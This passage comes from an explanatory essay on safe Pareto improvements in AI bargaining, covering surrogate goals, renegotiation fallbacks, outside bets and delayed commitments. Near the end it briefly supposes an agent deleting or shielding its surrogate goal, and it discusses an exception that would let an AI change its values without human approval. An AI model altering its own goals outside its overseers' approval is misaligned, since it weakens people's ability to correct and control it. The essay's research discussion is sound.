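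The outside bet works in a version of Chicken where each driver loses 9 points in a crash. If only one driver dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both swerve they get 3 each. Every outcome except the crash is worth 6 points in total. If both drivers write "dare", they commit to play one of the safe outcomes and give 24 points to the outsider. This leaves them with −9 each, exactly as if they had crashed, so they have no reason to write anything other than what they would have done. If each dares one time in six, the outsider collects 24 × 1/36, or two thirds of a point, on average. If the outsider gives the drivers that much in advance, each driver gains a third of a point whatever happens.

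Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods, but not outside bets, on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Combining written moves with payments between the players made improvements far more common than earlier methods had. Their method assumes players will keep their promises about what to do after writing their moves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements built from commitments that others can verify afterwards, which should be easier to trust than a claim about what an agent secretly wants.

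### Falling back after a clash

Makers could also leave their agents' demands unchanged and add a rule for what happens if those demands conflict. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider two AI assistants choosing one of three slots for a meeting between their owners. The first slot is worth 3 points to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses this, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both owners get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite because it expects the other to give way.

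A "renegotiation program" makes its usual demand first. If the demands clash and the other side also has such a program, each lists the outcomes it would accept, including only those at least as good for both sides as the clash. They then choose an outcome that appears on both lists. Here, both could accept the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well by accepting a certain fallback as by refusing it. The fallback guarantees each player the lowest payoff they could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the meeting example, this guarantee is 1 point each, so a clash leaves a player no worse off than giving in completely would have. The other side has no reason to provoke a clash, because the fallback gives it no more than it could have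 got by conceding.

This guarantee is worth more when a clash would be worse. In the $10 demand game, giving in completely and clashing can both leave a player with nothing, so the guarantee adds nothing and doesn't help makers divide the money. In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 points in a crash and a driver who swerves alone loses 1, so the guarantee would save each driver 99 points.

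If two AIs fail to agree, they could use the same method to simulate a war instead of fighting it, and accept the result. A lottery would also work if it gave each side the territory with the same probability that it would have won the war.

### Why a threatener might ignore the sphere

Threats depend on what the threatener believes the agent wants. If Alice thinks that Bob's agent is only pretending to care about burned money, she will threaten the $10,000. Baumann replies that Bob is then no worse off than before, because the agent still cares about Bob's money and responds to the button as it always did.

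Convincing Alice is hard because an agent that truly hates platinum spheres has good reason to hide it. Baumann suggests announcing the change before making it, or building the goal in from the start. A threatener that can accurately simulate the agent could check the goal for itself.

Yudkowsky raised a different problem, that the agent may not want to keep its new goal. It now wants to avoid the sphere, so it has reason to protect itself by adopting another surrogate goal, or to delete this one. Baumann's answer is to make the agent also care about keeping its goals. An updateless agent could avoid the problem without changing what it wants, by following a policy of taking threats involving the sphere seriously.

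A threatener who believes the agent has the surrogate goal may still threaten both that goal and the original one to raise the pressure. Baumann therefore suggests making the surrogate goal open-ended, so that the threatener can make a bigger threat by threatening to build a bigger sphere instead.

### Making threats more attractive

A surrogate goal can also attract threats that nobody would have made before. Suppose pressing the button costs Alice $300 in damage to her reputation on top of the $500, while burning her own $500 doesn't damage her reputation. If Bob's agent pays 40% of the time, threatening to press the button loses Alice $80 on average, so she wouldn't do it. Threatening to burn $500 earns her $100 on average, so she makes that threat. Bob then loses $400 on average, when he would have lost nothing without the surrogate goal.

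Bob could fix this by having the agent respond only to threats to burn $800, but he may not know about the $300. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem, in which only the threatener knows how much each threat would damage their reputation or how third parties would react. If Bob sets the figure too low, he invites threats, and if he sets it too high, Alice goes back to the button. Baumann recommends a surrogate for which the downsides to the threatener vary with circumstances in the same way as they do for the original threat, but such a surrogate is hard to find.

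A safety net can also make the agents bolder. In the agenda, DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If the parliaments appointed more aggressive commissions because war was no longer possible, a country that joined the scheme could yield more often. A party would therefore want to know that joining won't lead the other side to demand more.

DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. Under the stricter "foreknowledge independence", that demand must also be the one it would have made had it known the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% had it known this, meets only the first condition. Its higher demand could cause a real conflict with a counterpart that never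 joined.

So the order in which a maker does things may matter. An agent that gets its surrogate goal before deciding how much to demand has something to lose when it decides. If the maker sets the demands first, knowing that any threats will target the surrogate goal, the maker has less reason to be careful. For this reason, DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if makers adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

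The proofs about fallbacks also assume that nobody will bargain harder against agents that offer one. According to the agenda, this needs more work. The published program offers its fallback even to opponents who have become more aggressive, which invites exploitation. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would solve this but hasn't yet confirmed it.

### Which improvement?

Two makers who agree to avoid a war may still disagree about what should replace it. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine another version of the desert game in which a clash between leaders could also end with Aliceland peacefully annexing the desert. Both countries prefer this to war, but Bobbesia would rather have the original replacement. If each insists on its own favourite, the risk of war remains.

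Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a player can still benefit by accepting whichever improvement the other side wants. The player gives up little by doing this when the alternative is war, although it may teach others to ask for more. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of the problem by having each side list the outcomes it would accept, so the two sides don't have to name the same outcome in advance. They also show that this can't guarantee anything better than the payoff from giving in completely. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements more common but generally harder to choose between, since each side can ask for more of the gain.

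The agenda's main concern is that developers or early AI systems will rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a surrogate goal, the AI could never adopt one. DiGiovanni proposes an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to approve them, and thinks the added risk would be minimal. A cautious developer might disagree, because the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied.

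The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It also wants to give AI companies a short list of mistakes to avoid. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material.

### Sharing secrets and waiting to commit

Some conflicts happen because each side hides information. In Schelling's house example, the sale could fall through if the buyer hid his $20,000 valuation, the seller hid her $15,000 minimum and both bluffed too hard. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite earlier work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on bargaining programs that can disclose private information conditionally. The buyer's program might reveal his valuation only if the seller's program is bound to reveal her minimum and settle halfway between the two figures,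 at $17,500. This assumes that each program can check the other's figure and can't use it for anything else. It removes the bluffing, but the makers still have to accept the same rule for dividing the gain, and they may disagree about which rule is fair.

A maker could instead build an agent whose commitments bind only after a delay. The agenda describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. If both commitments took effect a week later, each AI would see the conflict in time to change its demand. This works only if checking takes less than a week and neither AI can bind itself immediately. If one could, it would lock in its 60%, and the other would have to choose between accepting 40% and a conflict. Even if both commitments were delayed, each AI might hold out until the last minute, expecting the other to give way.

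### Whose fears does the agent have?

Surrogate goals would be useless if everyone took literally Lee's claim that dealing with a made agent means dealing with its maker. Bob doesn't care whether Alice burns her money, so if she treats his agent as Bob himself, she will keep threatening the $10,000. The design protects Bob only if Alice accepts that his agent can want to avoid her burning her money even though he doesn't care.

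She will accept this only if the agent gives in as readily as it would have without the surrogate goal. So the agent keeps the bargaining position that Bob's real vulnerability gave him, even though carrying out the threat no longer hurts Bob. Similarly, the commissions in the desert game inherit their parliaments' fear of war even after the parliaments no longer need it.

The other designs also depend on the other side believing that the agent differs from its maker. A seller who would never tell the buyer her lowest price might tell a program that can't misuse the information. An agent that has to wait a week before committing reassures its opponent only if its maker can't replace it with a faster one.

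Nesov would judge all these agents by the decision to build them, just as he would judge the $9 rock by the decision to send it. Giving an agent a surrogate goal, unlike sending the rock, doesn't leave the other side worse off, so Alice has no reason to discourage it. If Bob also made the agent harder to intimidate and hoped she wouldn't notice, she would have a reason to ignore the bonfire and use the button instead.
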